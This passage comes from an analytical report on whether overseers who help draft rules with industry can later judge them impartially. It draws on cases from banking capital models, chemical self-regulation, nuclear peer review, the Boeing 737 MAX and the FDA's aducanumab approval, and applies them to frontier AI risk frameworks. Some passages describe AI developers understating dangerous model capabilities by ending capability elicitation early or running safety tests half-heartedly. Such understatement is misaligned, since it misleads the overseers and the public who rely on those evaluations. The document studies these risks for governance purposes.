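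The pattern seems to be different in crises. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, used the same retirement rule and found that banks with a new chief executive in a crisis bailed out fewer insolvent borrowers, so credit went to better uses. Newcomers were therefore sometimes right to be stricter, but strictness alone is poor evidence that the previous judge was biased.

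The original laboratory finding has also been hard to replicate. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) tried to replicate Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The hiring studies are therefore better evidence here than Staw's experiment, which inspired them.

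Researchers also disagree about the cause. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people responsible for the original choice persisted because they liked the chosen option more. People who were not responsible but preferred the same option persisted just as much. If that is right, replacing the adviser with someone who also thinks 30% is sensible will achieve little. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious entrapment*, add that a newcomer who feels a personal connection to the first decision-maker may adopt that person's commitment.

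The bias may also be hard to see from outside. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), people responsible for a failing decision looked for the same information as everyone else, but interpreted it more favourably. An overseer might request every test log from the developer, read them all, and still conclude too readily that the harm was bad luck.

### When a company can hold a regulator to its advice

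The law can restrain a regulator that has changed its mind and is willing to say so. The most direct way to do this would be estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. American courts rarely allow estoppel against the federal government.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn from other work without losing the pension. The office described a rule that Congress had already changed. Richmond relied on the advice, earned too much and lost $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. The Court left open whether estoppel, which would hold the government to its advice, might ever succeed in another kind of case, but noted that it had reversed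 every finding of estoppel against the government it had reviewed. It also worried that agencies would give less advice if bad advice bound the government.

A company facing a fine has a better argument, that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 over its handling of toxic chemicals. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own rule but threw out the fine because the company could not reasonably have known about that reading. One of its reasons was that different offices of the agency had disagreed about what the rule meant. Informal advice can become evidence in such a dispute even if it isn't binding.

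The EU law principle of legitimate expectations protects people who relied on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from a competent authority. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer accepted a European payment to stop delivering milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules based milk quotas on production in a year when he had produced none. The Court of Justice held that he could legitimately expect that joining the official scheme would not make him lose his place in the market.

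The principle generally doesn't protect someone who relied on an assurance that contradicts the law, so Richmond might well have lost in Europe too. Asking the wrong authority doesn't help either. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a fine for breaking EU competition law by citing advice from their lawyers or a decision by a national competition authority.

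The European and American systems differ most when the legal standard is vague. Suppose the overseer in the invented case is a regulator and the law requires an "adequate" threshold. Neither its suggestion of 20% nor its later silence is a precise assurance that 30% is fine, and in an American court the suggestion might even help the regulator by showing that it had warned the developer. But suppose an authorised official had written, "30% would satisfy us." A European developer could then argue that the assurance was precise and consistent with the law, since reasonable people can disagree about what "adequate" means. An American developer would struggle to make the advice binding, but could argue that a fine was unfair. Such advice usually wouldn't stop the regulator in either system from demanding a stricter threshold for future models.

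A cautious regulator may keep its advice too vague for anyone to rely on, which makes the advice less useful. Evaluators without legal powers don't have this problem, because they impose no fines that a court could overturn.

### What the draft leaves out

The first draft can also influence an overseer that has no attachment to its own advice. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring, in which people start from the figure in front of them and don't adjust far enough from it.

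The developer's 50% is more informative than a wheel of fortune, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But the overseer's 20% may still be a compromise between its own view and a number it should have ignored. If it had chosen a figure before seeing the developer's, it might have asked for 5%.

A draft's omissions may matter more than its figures. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed. If they had noticed what was missing, their figure should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

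A risk framework is also partly a list of ways things can go wrong, and a reader can miss a gap in the same way. In the invented case, both sides argued about how often the model succeeds in a single attempt. Suppose a user can try ten times, each attempt is independent, and one success is enough to do harm. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the success rate for one attempt. That chance is 97% at the developer's threshold of 30%, and still 89% at the overseer's 20%. The overseer argued over the number already in the draft, but a limit on repeated attempts might have done more good.

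Anchoring first makes the standard itself worse. It also weakens the later judgement if the overseer uses the same list of risks to investigate the harm. Unlike the other mechanisms, it could affect an overseer that read the draft carefully and never replied.

### Shared blame

Finally, an overseer may see clearly that the threshold was too lax and still have a reason not to say so. Someone might ask why it didn't object at the time, and it would be embarrassing to admit that it suggested 20% and then dropped the suggestion.

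Accountants distinguish the threat from self-review, where an accountant may fail to find an error, from the threat from self-interest, where the accountant has found it and would prefer that nobody else did. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, a pronouncement on reviewers' ethics, lists the discovery of a significant error in earlier work by one's own firm as a threat from self-interest.

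*Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, models the same temptation in bank supervision. The regulator in their model wants a reputation for monitoring banks well. Closing a failing bank suggests that the monitoring was poor, so the regulator is too slow to close it, even if the bank doesn't lobby for delay.

Shared blame and commitment to an earlier view can both lead an overseer to write a lenient report, but publicity affects them differently. If the exchange stays private, the overseer can condemn the threshold without admitting that it supported it, though it may still sincerely believe that 30% was reasonable. If the exchange is public, the overseer has more to lose by condemning a threshold it supported. But an overseer that publicly asked for 20% can gain from condemning the 30% threshold, because the harm makes its warning look wise. Publicity therefore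 makes blame a stronger motive but doesn't always make the overseer more lenient.

It is also awkward to tell people that a rule you discussed with them was bad. Angelovski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected to explain their ratings face to face were much more likely to distort them. An evaluator that needs the developer's cooperation for its next test will probably have many such conversations.

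### What an insider can see

On the other hand, helping with a framework may make an overseer better at inspecting it. In the invented case, the overseer knows that the developer first wanted 50%, what evidence it offered for that figure, and that the developer had heard the case for 20%. The overseer's memory of that conversation could be the most damaging evidence against the developer, and an outsider might take months to learn what was said, or never learn it.

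Research on lending supports the general point. *Do Relationships Matter*, by Drexler and Schoar, found that borrowers whose usual loan officer went on leave were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank expected the absence. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, by Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information and increased their risks. In auditing, Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan (2002) found that auditors of companies that went bankrupt were more likely to have given no warning if the relationship was in its early years.

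But these studies are about knowing a client, which is possible without advising it. An overseer's employee could read every draft and attend every meeting without suggesting anything. To find out whether giving advice itself weakens judgment, we would need to compare the adviser with that silent observer, and both with a newcomer who has the same documents.

A simpler test compares different parts of the same framework. Suppose researchers plant 20 flaws in a copy of it, ten in clauses the adviser suggested and ten in clauses the adviser never discussed. A newcomer who has never seen the framework finds five in each group. The adviser finds only four in their own clauses but eight in the others, three more than the newcomer, because they know the framework. If that familiarity had helped equally with their own clauses, they would have found eight there too, so their involvement made them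 miss four flaws and do slightly worse there than the newcomer.

To test whether advisers overlook flaws in their own clauses because they want to defend their work, researchers would have to add the flaws after the adviser had finished. Advisers have normally removed the flaws they can recognise, so they are bad at seeing the ones that remain and would miss more of them even without that motive. The test would also miss the effect of shared blame unless the published results included the adviser's name and earlier comments, because an anonymous reviewer has no reputation to protect.

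## When does writing rules together with industry work?

Helping to write rules may make an overseer a weaker judge of them, but it can still be worthwhile if the rules are much better as a result. Companies and public authorities have written rules together for decades in pollution control, banking and aviation, so there is some evidence on how this improves the rules and what goes wrong.

### The case for involving firms early

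Firms usually know more about their own operations than any official does. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a Californian manufacturer that released hydrocarbons when it rolled metal. The law required a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The company convinced the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber would, and the switch saved the company millions of dollars. An official writing one rule for every factory would probably never have thought of changing the oil.

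Frontier AI developers may have an even bigger advantage over their regulators, because many safety practices are new and the developers are inventing them. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to do this work, and they warn that detailed rules can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Google has replaced its 2024 risk framework three times. If a legislature had copied the original into law, officials might still be enforcing it.

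Firms may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. They have had a chance to point out what won't work, and they can hardly call the result unreasonable. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) cites social psychology research suggesting that people who take part in a decision see it as more legitimate, whether or not it goes their way. Willingness may matter more for AI than for scrubbers, because a developer that thinks a safety test is pointless can run it half-heartedly and still report a result.

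Excluding firms from the formal process doesn't keep them away from officials. Supporters of joint rule-writing point out that agencies have always negotiated informally with the companies they regulate. If the talks are official, other groups can at least join them.

### Why cooperation pays, and why it invites capture

Scholz used a simple game to explain when a firm and an agency will cooperate. Each year the firm either complies in good faith or evades the rules where it can. The agency is either flexible, accepting a thicker oil in place of a scrubber, or insists on the letter of the law. The table shows how much pollution each combination removes in a year and what it costs the firm. Scholz based the outcomes where both sides cooperate or neither does on real Californian cases, using rough estimates, and made up the other two.

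| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on the letter of the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In a single year, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by insisting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both follow these incentives, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

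The outcome can change if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose the agency plays "tit for tat", which means it is flexible in the first year and afterward only if the firm complied the year before. Suppose also that the firm values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, Scholz's estimate for an ordinary corporation. Complying every year then costs the firm $2 million, plus $1.6 million, plus $1.28 million and so on, for a total of $10 million. Evading every year costs $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later one, which comes to $13 million after the same discounting. So even a firm that cares only about money should comply. It would evade if it valued next year's dollar at less than 50 cents, as a company close to bankruptcy might.

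*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) built a theory of enforcement on this result. In its pyramid of responses, the regulator starts with persuasion, where most of its work should stay. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, a fine, a criminal prosecution, the suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The middle steps are important because firms know that a regulator that can only revoke licences will hardly ever dare to do so.

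Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to start with persuasion, partly because Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies found that managers often did expensive things simply because the law required them, even where nobody was ever prosecuted. These managers resented inspectors who treated them as cheats. But other managers, or the same ones at other times, would exploit a regulator that only persuaded. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will never obey, and the other 75% will obey if they believe the government will punish the 5%.

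A second pyramid, which applies to a whole industry, starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the next step is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. A law requiring a regulator to approve each developer's risk framework would fit this description, and the EU's Code of Practice partly fits it.

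The conditions that help cooperation also help capture. A study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of them from that industry. The game predicts this pattern because people who meet repeatedly can build trust, but a theory of capture predicts it too. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent corruption, but this also breaks up the relationships that make cooperation possible. Frontier AI fits the pattern closely, with a handful of companies in one industry and a small pool of experts who move between companies and overseers.

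The table shows what would happen if capture made the agency so sympathetic to the firm that it stayed flexible even when the firm cheated. Evading every year would cost the firm only $5 million, half the cost of complying, and the pollution removed would fall from 100 tons to 50. Yet Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some sympathy is useful. An agency that cares a little about the firm's costs won't demand a scrubber from a company that has already cut its emissions by more than the scrubber would. They call this "efficient capture", although it wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public gains. A good regulator therefore needs to avoid demanding too much of firms that cooperate and still be willing to punish those that don't.

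They propose tripartism to preserve that willingness. The public-interest group would see the regulator's information and join the negotiations. It could itself sue or prosecute the firm, so the firm would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If the group's leaders became too lenient, rivals could expose them and take their place.

Ayres and Braithwaite respond to the objection that campaigners will prefer a fight to a good compromise. They argue that groups settle for symbolic victories mainly when they have no real influence, and that a group without information can't tell a firm that is cheating from one that is cooperating. They admit that a later study by Scholz is awkward for their argument, because it found that workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by the number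 of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. Tripartism is easiest to imagine in a unionised factory, where an elected safety representative can walk round with the inspector. They say it will fail where the weaker party has no power base or information. AI has no obvious equivalent of the union. A severe accident would put the general public at risk, and a developer can't safely show every campaign group how its model helped with a weapon.

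### Negotiated rules in the United States

American agencies have tried something close to tripartism to write rules. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings together companies, campaign groups, state officials and others before it publishes a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that participants weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept. Under a 1990 law, the agency must announce the talks, let outsiders watch and then invite public comments on the draft as usual.

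*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested whether negotiating rules saves time and prevents lawsuits, as supporters had promised. Of the roughly 47,600 final rules that agencies completed from 1983 to the end of 1996, only 35 were negotiated. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed 12 of the 35. An earlier study of four of the EPA's negotiated rules found that they took an average of 2.1 years, compared with 3.0 years for its substantial rules in general. When Coglianese counted all 12, the average was 2.8 years, and the saving disappeared once three unfinished rules were included. A rule to protect farmworkers from pesticides took almost seven years.

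Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court. By Coglianese's count, 26% of the agency's conventional rules and 35% of its major rules were challenged. This is good evidence against the promise that negotiation reduces lawsuits, but it doesn't show that negotiation causes them. If negotiated rules had the same 35% chance of being challenged as major rules, six or more challenges out of 12 would happen about one time in five.

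Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, accused Coglianese of using the wrong start and end dates and of including a negotiation that the agency had abandoned. Harter put the time saved at about 32% and said that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the negotiators had agreed. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that these criticisms lacked support, and stood by the original findings.

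Freeman and Langbein thought that time and lawsuits were the wrong things to measure. With research support from the EPA, they summarised a two-part study of participants' views by Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin. In the first part, more than 100 people from eight negotiations rated the final rule on a scale from –5 to +5. The average was 2.1, and 79% gave a positive score. The second part added participants in conventional rulemaking. Negotiators reported learning more, producing better rules and being more satisfied than this group did. The difference in satisfaction remained after allowing for how much they thought their own organisation had gained. Participants saw big business and the agency as the most influential parties under both methods, so negotiation did not seem to give industry extra power.

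Coglianese, who had read a draft of the second part, was less impressed. In that draft, 85% of negotiators said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of other participants, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A rule that satisfied the participants may still have been bad for everyone else. Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as acceptability to the participants, who were not equally prepared. When participants were asked what information they had needed, 70% of the business answers were that they already had everything, but no environmental representative said so. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that taking part in negotiations is worth little without information. These studies also stop when the rule is finished, so they can't show whether agencies later enforce negotiated rules less strictly.

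### Plans and codes that firms write themselves

Regulators can also use firms' knowledge by requiring them to write and follow their own risk plans instead of prescribing particular measures. This is called management-based regulation. A food company, for example, may have to identify the points where contamination could enter its products, set limits for each one and keep records for inspectors. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach is most useful when firms differ a lot and their results are hard to measure. A regulator could require specific equipment if firms were all alike, or set a limit and let them decide how to meet it if it could measure the results.

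Coglianese and Colton Crum applied the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They think the law should work like a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but protects other people only if someone holds it firmly.

Writing rules with industry is attractive when the regulator can't measure results, but not being able to measure them also makes it hard to keep control. The regulator can check that a firm has a plan and followed it, but it will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Researchers have therefore learned most from cases where they could measure the results themselves.

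Lori Bennear (2007) studied laws in fourteen American states that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Some of the laws didn't require factories to carry out the plan. Bennear used a national register of toxic releases to follow about 31,000 factories, comparing states with and without such laws before and after the laws took effect. Factories that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Perhaps the factories found cheap improvements while planning and then ran out of them. The factories reported their own releases, so part of the drop could come from changes in reporting, though factories in the other states reported to the same register.

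The chemical industry's own code did worse. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety practices. Every member of the main US trade association had to adopt it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used the same register to compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that taking part raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. The association did not expel members that ignored the code, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The association later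 required outside certification.

The operators of American nuclear power plants also police themselves, apparently with more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how the institute presented the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run company had to face the others. The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance.

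Even so, embarrassment was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that the institute's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

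Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decade after the institute opened. But Rees's book is a case study without a comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules over the same period. The book is therefore better evidence of how peer pressure worked than of how much it improved safety.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking is the closest match to risk frameworks, because bank regulators let banks measure the risk that determines how strictly the rules apply to them. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on capital, signed in 1988, a bank needed €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies, however risky the borrowers were. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest.

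The second agreement, Basel II of 2004, tried to fix this by using what banks knew about their customers. A bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to repay within a year. It then put the estimate into the regulators' formula to calculate how much capital it had to hold. National supervisors had to approve a bank's models before it could use them. The arrangement had most of what advocates of early involvement want, since firms supplied the knowledge, regulators set the overall standard, and an official examined every model.

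It also rewarded banks for low estimates of default risk. On the formula's standard assumptions, a bank needs about €7.4 million of capital for €100 million of ordinary company loans with a 1% chance of default. If it reports 0.5% instead, it needs about €5.6 million, a quarter less.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) checked German banks' estimates against what happened. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old rules. Many companies also borrowed from more than one bank, so the paper could compare how different banks rated the same company in the same year, depending on whether the rating affected the bank's capital.

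The banks' estimates under the new system were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the old rules, although the banks held less capital against them. The recession after 2008 can't easily explain this, because it hit both groups of loans. The low estimates don't look like an honest mistake either, since the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), adds that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks, which could afford to build models, also gained at the expense of small ones.

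The supervisors who approved these models may have been overwhelmed. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche (2014) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that the risk banks reported fell once they had approval. The fall was greater among banks short of capital, and in countries where the supervisor had many such banks to oversee. A large bank has many models, and a supervisor with a small staff depends on the bank to explain them.

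They may also have been reluctant to find fault with models they had approved. A rough test of this came in 2014, when the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks in the euro area from national authorities, which had approved most of the models in use. Its review of models at 65 banks, completed in 2021, found more than 5,800 shortcomings. The banks had to add about €275 billion to their risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to calculate how much capital they need. We would expect this if the original supervisors had been lenient about their own decisions. But the central bank also had more resources and applied stricter standards, and national officials worked on the review, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing supervisors.

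Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. In 2017 regulators still let banks use their own models, but agreed to phase in a floor requiring those banks to hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard rules require.

A frontier AI developer is in much the same position as these banks. It runs the tests that show how dangerous its model is, and a worse result means more spending on security or a delayed release. It could get a convenient result without lying if it stopped trying to draw out the model's abilities a little early, just as a bank could choose the more flattering of two reasonable risk models.

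Outsiders would find it much harder to detect an underestimated risk in AI than in banking. If a bank predicts that 1% of its 10,000 borrowers will default and 2% do, there are 200 defaults instead of 100, a difference too large to blame on chance. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe when the true figure is 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% at the developer's figure and 82% at the true one, so a decade without one would barely help outsiders tell which figure is right.

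Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, nevertheless proposes to borrow from bank regulation. Developers would need stronger safeguards for models with a higher "Effective Compute-at-Risk", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by one score for the model's autonomy and another for its reach, each between 0 and 1. Mehta concedes that such figures are only estimates, but says the same of banks' risk weights, which have proved useful in practice. The German evidence suggests that such estimates also drift in whichever direction saves money. A developer that reported an autonomy score of 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the model's total. To provide some protection against this, Mehta would have a government coordinator rescore a model when its reach changed and set a minimum reach score for very capable models. Mehta would also give more weight to hours of testing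 by independent testers.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can lose track of what it has approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. Boeing gave the MAX software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. Late in development, it increased how far the software could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key officials who had looked at the earlier version didn't learn of the change. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the regulator said they had felt undue pressure.

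Delegation spared the regulator from hiring enough engineers itself, but left it with too few people to notice that the software had changed. The best argument for involving firms early is that they know more than officials do, but an agency that shares the drafting because it lacks expertise will probably also lack the expertise to check the result. Schuett and colleagues accept this, and want governments to urgently build up their regulators' capacity while developers still have room to choose their own methods.

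Publishing results helps, but it was not enough for Responsible Care, whose members reported their toxic releases throughout. The nuclear operators also faced penalties from their insurer and from a regulator that could close a plant. They had an unusually strong reason to police each other, because another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against all of them. AI developers may share that fear, but they compete for the same customers. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping a badly run plant elsewhere.

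Penalties also seem to work better when the overseer doesn't have to admit a mistake to impose them. Since the late 1990s, regulators have also let banks use their own models to predict trading losses. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that its actual losses should exceed only one day in a hundred, or two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. If losses exceed the forecast five times in a year, the bank's capital requirement normally starts to rise, and if they exceed it ten times, the multiplier in the formula goes up by a third. Nobody has to argue about whether the supervisor should have approved the model. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002) studied six large American banks and found that the banks' forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. But many banks' trading models failed badly in 2008, so a penalty based on past errors gives little protection against a kind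 of loss nobody has seen before.

Rules written with industry seem to have worked best when outsiders could measure the results, bad results reliably led to a penalty, and the regulator had enough skilled staff to notice when a firm changed something. These conditions come from comparing a few very different industries in hindsight, and nobody has tested them together. AI falls furthest short on the first, because the harms that matter most are rare and therefore hard to measure. The nearest substitute may be for someone other than the developer to repeat a sample of its tests on the same model and publish how much the results differ. A developer whose own tests repeatedly understated the risk would then face tighter limits. The developer should not choose or pay the tester, since factories in India got more flattering pollution reports from auditors they had hired themselves.

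## What happens when drug regulators advise the companies they will judge?

Drug regulators have long advised companies on medicines they later approve or reject. A large trial takes years, so a company wants to know beforehand whether the regulator will accept its design. Good advice also benefits patients, because people who volunteer for a badly designed trial take risks without anyone learning much. Investigators in the United States and Europe have examined what happens when a regulator judges a medicine it has advised on.

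### How a company gets advice from the FDA

Suppose a company has a new drug for heart failure, and a small trial suggests that it works. The company sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a written request for a meeting and a list of questions. It might ask whether one trial of 3,000 patients would be enough, or whether fewer hospital admissions would count as a benefit. If the FDA agrees to meet, the company sends its data several weeks ahead. FDA staff send preliminary answers a few days before the meeting, and the company can cancel the meeting if it is happy with them.

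The FDA has several types of formal meeting and aims to hold each within a set time.

| Type | Typical purpose | Target, counted from the request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Restarting a stalled development programme | 30 days |
| B | Milestones, such as the first human trial or the final application | 60 days |
| B (end of phase) | Planning the large trials that follow the small ones | 70 days |
| C | Most other questions | 75 days |
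| D | One or two narrow issues | 50 days |
| INTERACT | Very early questions about unusual products | 75 days |

Within 30 days of meeting a company, FDA staff normally issue official minutes that record what the two sides agreed, where they disagreed and what each will do next. But the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) pointed out in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) that FDA policy did not require formal minutes for every meeting or tell staff how to keep the records. The minutes stay confidential while the company develops the drug. The FDA publishes many of them if it approves the drug, so outsiders can usually read the advice only after the decision it may have influenced.

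This advice normally binds nobody. The company can ignore it, and the FDA can change its mind when it sees the results.

### Special protocol assessments

A company that wants more certainty can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, a procedure Congress wrote into law in 1997. It is mainly for the large trials that a company will rely on to prove a drug works. The company submits its full trial plan, including whom it will enroll, what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If the two sides agree, they put the agreement in writing.

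After the trial starts, the FDA can abandon the agreement without the company's consent only if the director of the reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. The director must explain this in writing and offer the company a meeting. The agreement covers the trial's design, not its results, so a company can follow it exactly and still fail to get approval.

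The FDA withdrew from one such agreement in 2013. It had agreed to a trial in which the company Amarin tested Vascepa, a purified fish oil, on people who already took statins. The trial succeeded, showing that Vascepa lowered their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. But trials had meanwhile shown that other drugs lowered triglycerides without preventing heart attacks, so the FDA no longer stood by the agreement and rejected Amarin's appeals. A longer trial later found about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people who took Vascepa, though some critics think its placebo made the benefit look larger than it was. The FDA approved wider use of the drug in 2019.

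This procedure protects companies from a regulator that changes its mind too easily. It does little to stop a regulator from sticking to bad advice, and may make that more likely. Suppose an AI regulator had agreed in this way to the invented 30% threshold discussed earlier. A new official who merely preferred 20% could not reopen the question, but one with new evidence that models scoring 28% were dangerous could. The agreement would be in writing, though, so anyone who read it later could see exactly what the regulator had accepted.

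### The aducanumab working group

The best-documented case of advice going wrong is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce investigated the case for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents for *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen began two large trials with the same design in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the rest of the data came in, one trial showed slower mental decline and the other did not.

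In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a Type C meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data in a joint working group. From July 2019 to July 2020 they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges (the committees' own breakdown adds up to 118), including more than 40 meetings of the working group. Biogen completed its application at the end of that period.

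HHS OIG later found that the FDA's official file on the approval contained records of only five meetings from the same period. Biogen wrote the notes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA, although under FDA guidance the agency should write the minutes of formal meetings. The House committees identified at least four more meetings that may have had no notes. They also found 66 calls and email exchanges with no official record beyond the emails that scheduled them.

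Around October 2019, the working group also stopped inviting the FDA statisticians who had been its main sceptics. They had raised concerns, and in September one of them had told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness.

In November 2020 the FDA took the drug to a panel of outside experts. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing papers for such a panel, but this time they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could read drafts of the FDA's responses while still writing its own sections, but the statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due. FDA staff also asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the staff had written for the agency's section into the company's section, and the final document presented it as Biogen's.

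None of the panel's members recommended approval, and an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably to the drug in April 2021. For nine months the FDA had been considering traditional approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. About three weeks after the council met, the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, which requires only an effect on a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The marker in this case was amyloid. Yet the FDA had written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using amyloid in this way, and Dunn had told the panel that the agency was not doing so. The director of the biostatistics office objected to any kind of approval, but the FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

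The FDA's advice on aducanumab's label went further than the evidence. Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, but in June 2020 the FDA suggested a draft label for Alzheimer's patients in general. Some of Biogen's own staff worried about this, partly because nobody knew how safe the drug was for sicker patients. The company does not appear to have told the FDA about their doubts, and a company has little reason to correct a regulator whose advice is too generous. The FDA argued that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage, and that patients who got worse during treatment might fall outside a narrower label. After public criticism, it narrowed the label at Biogen's request, a month after approval.

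Biogen launched the drug at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in certain studies. Two years later Biogen stopped selling the drug, though the FDA had never ordered it to, and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm the drug's benefit.

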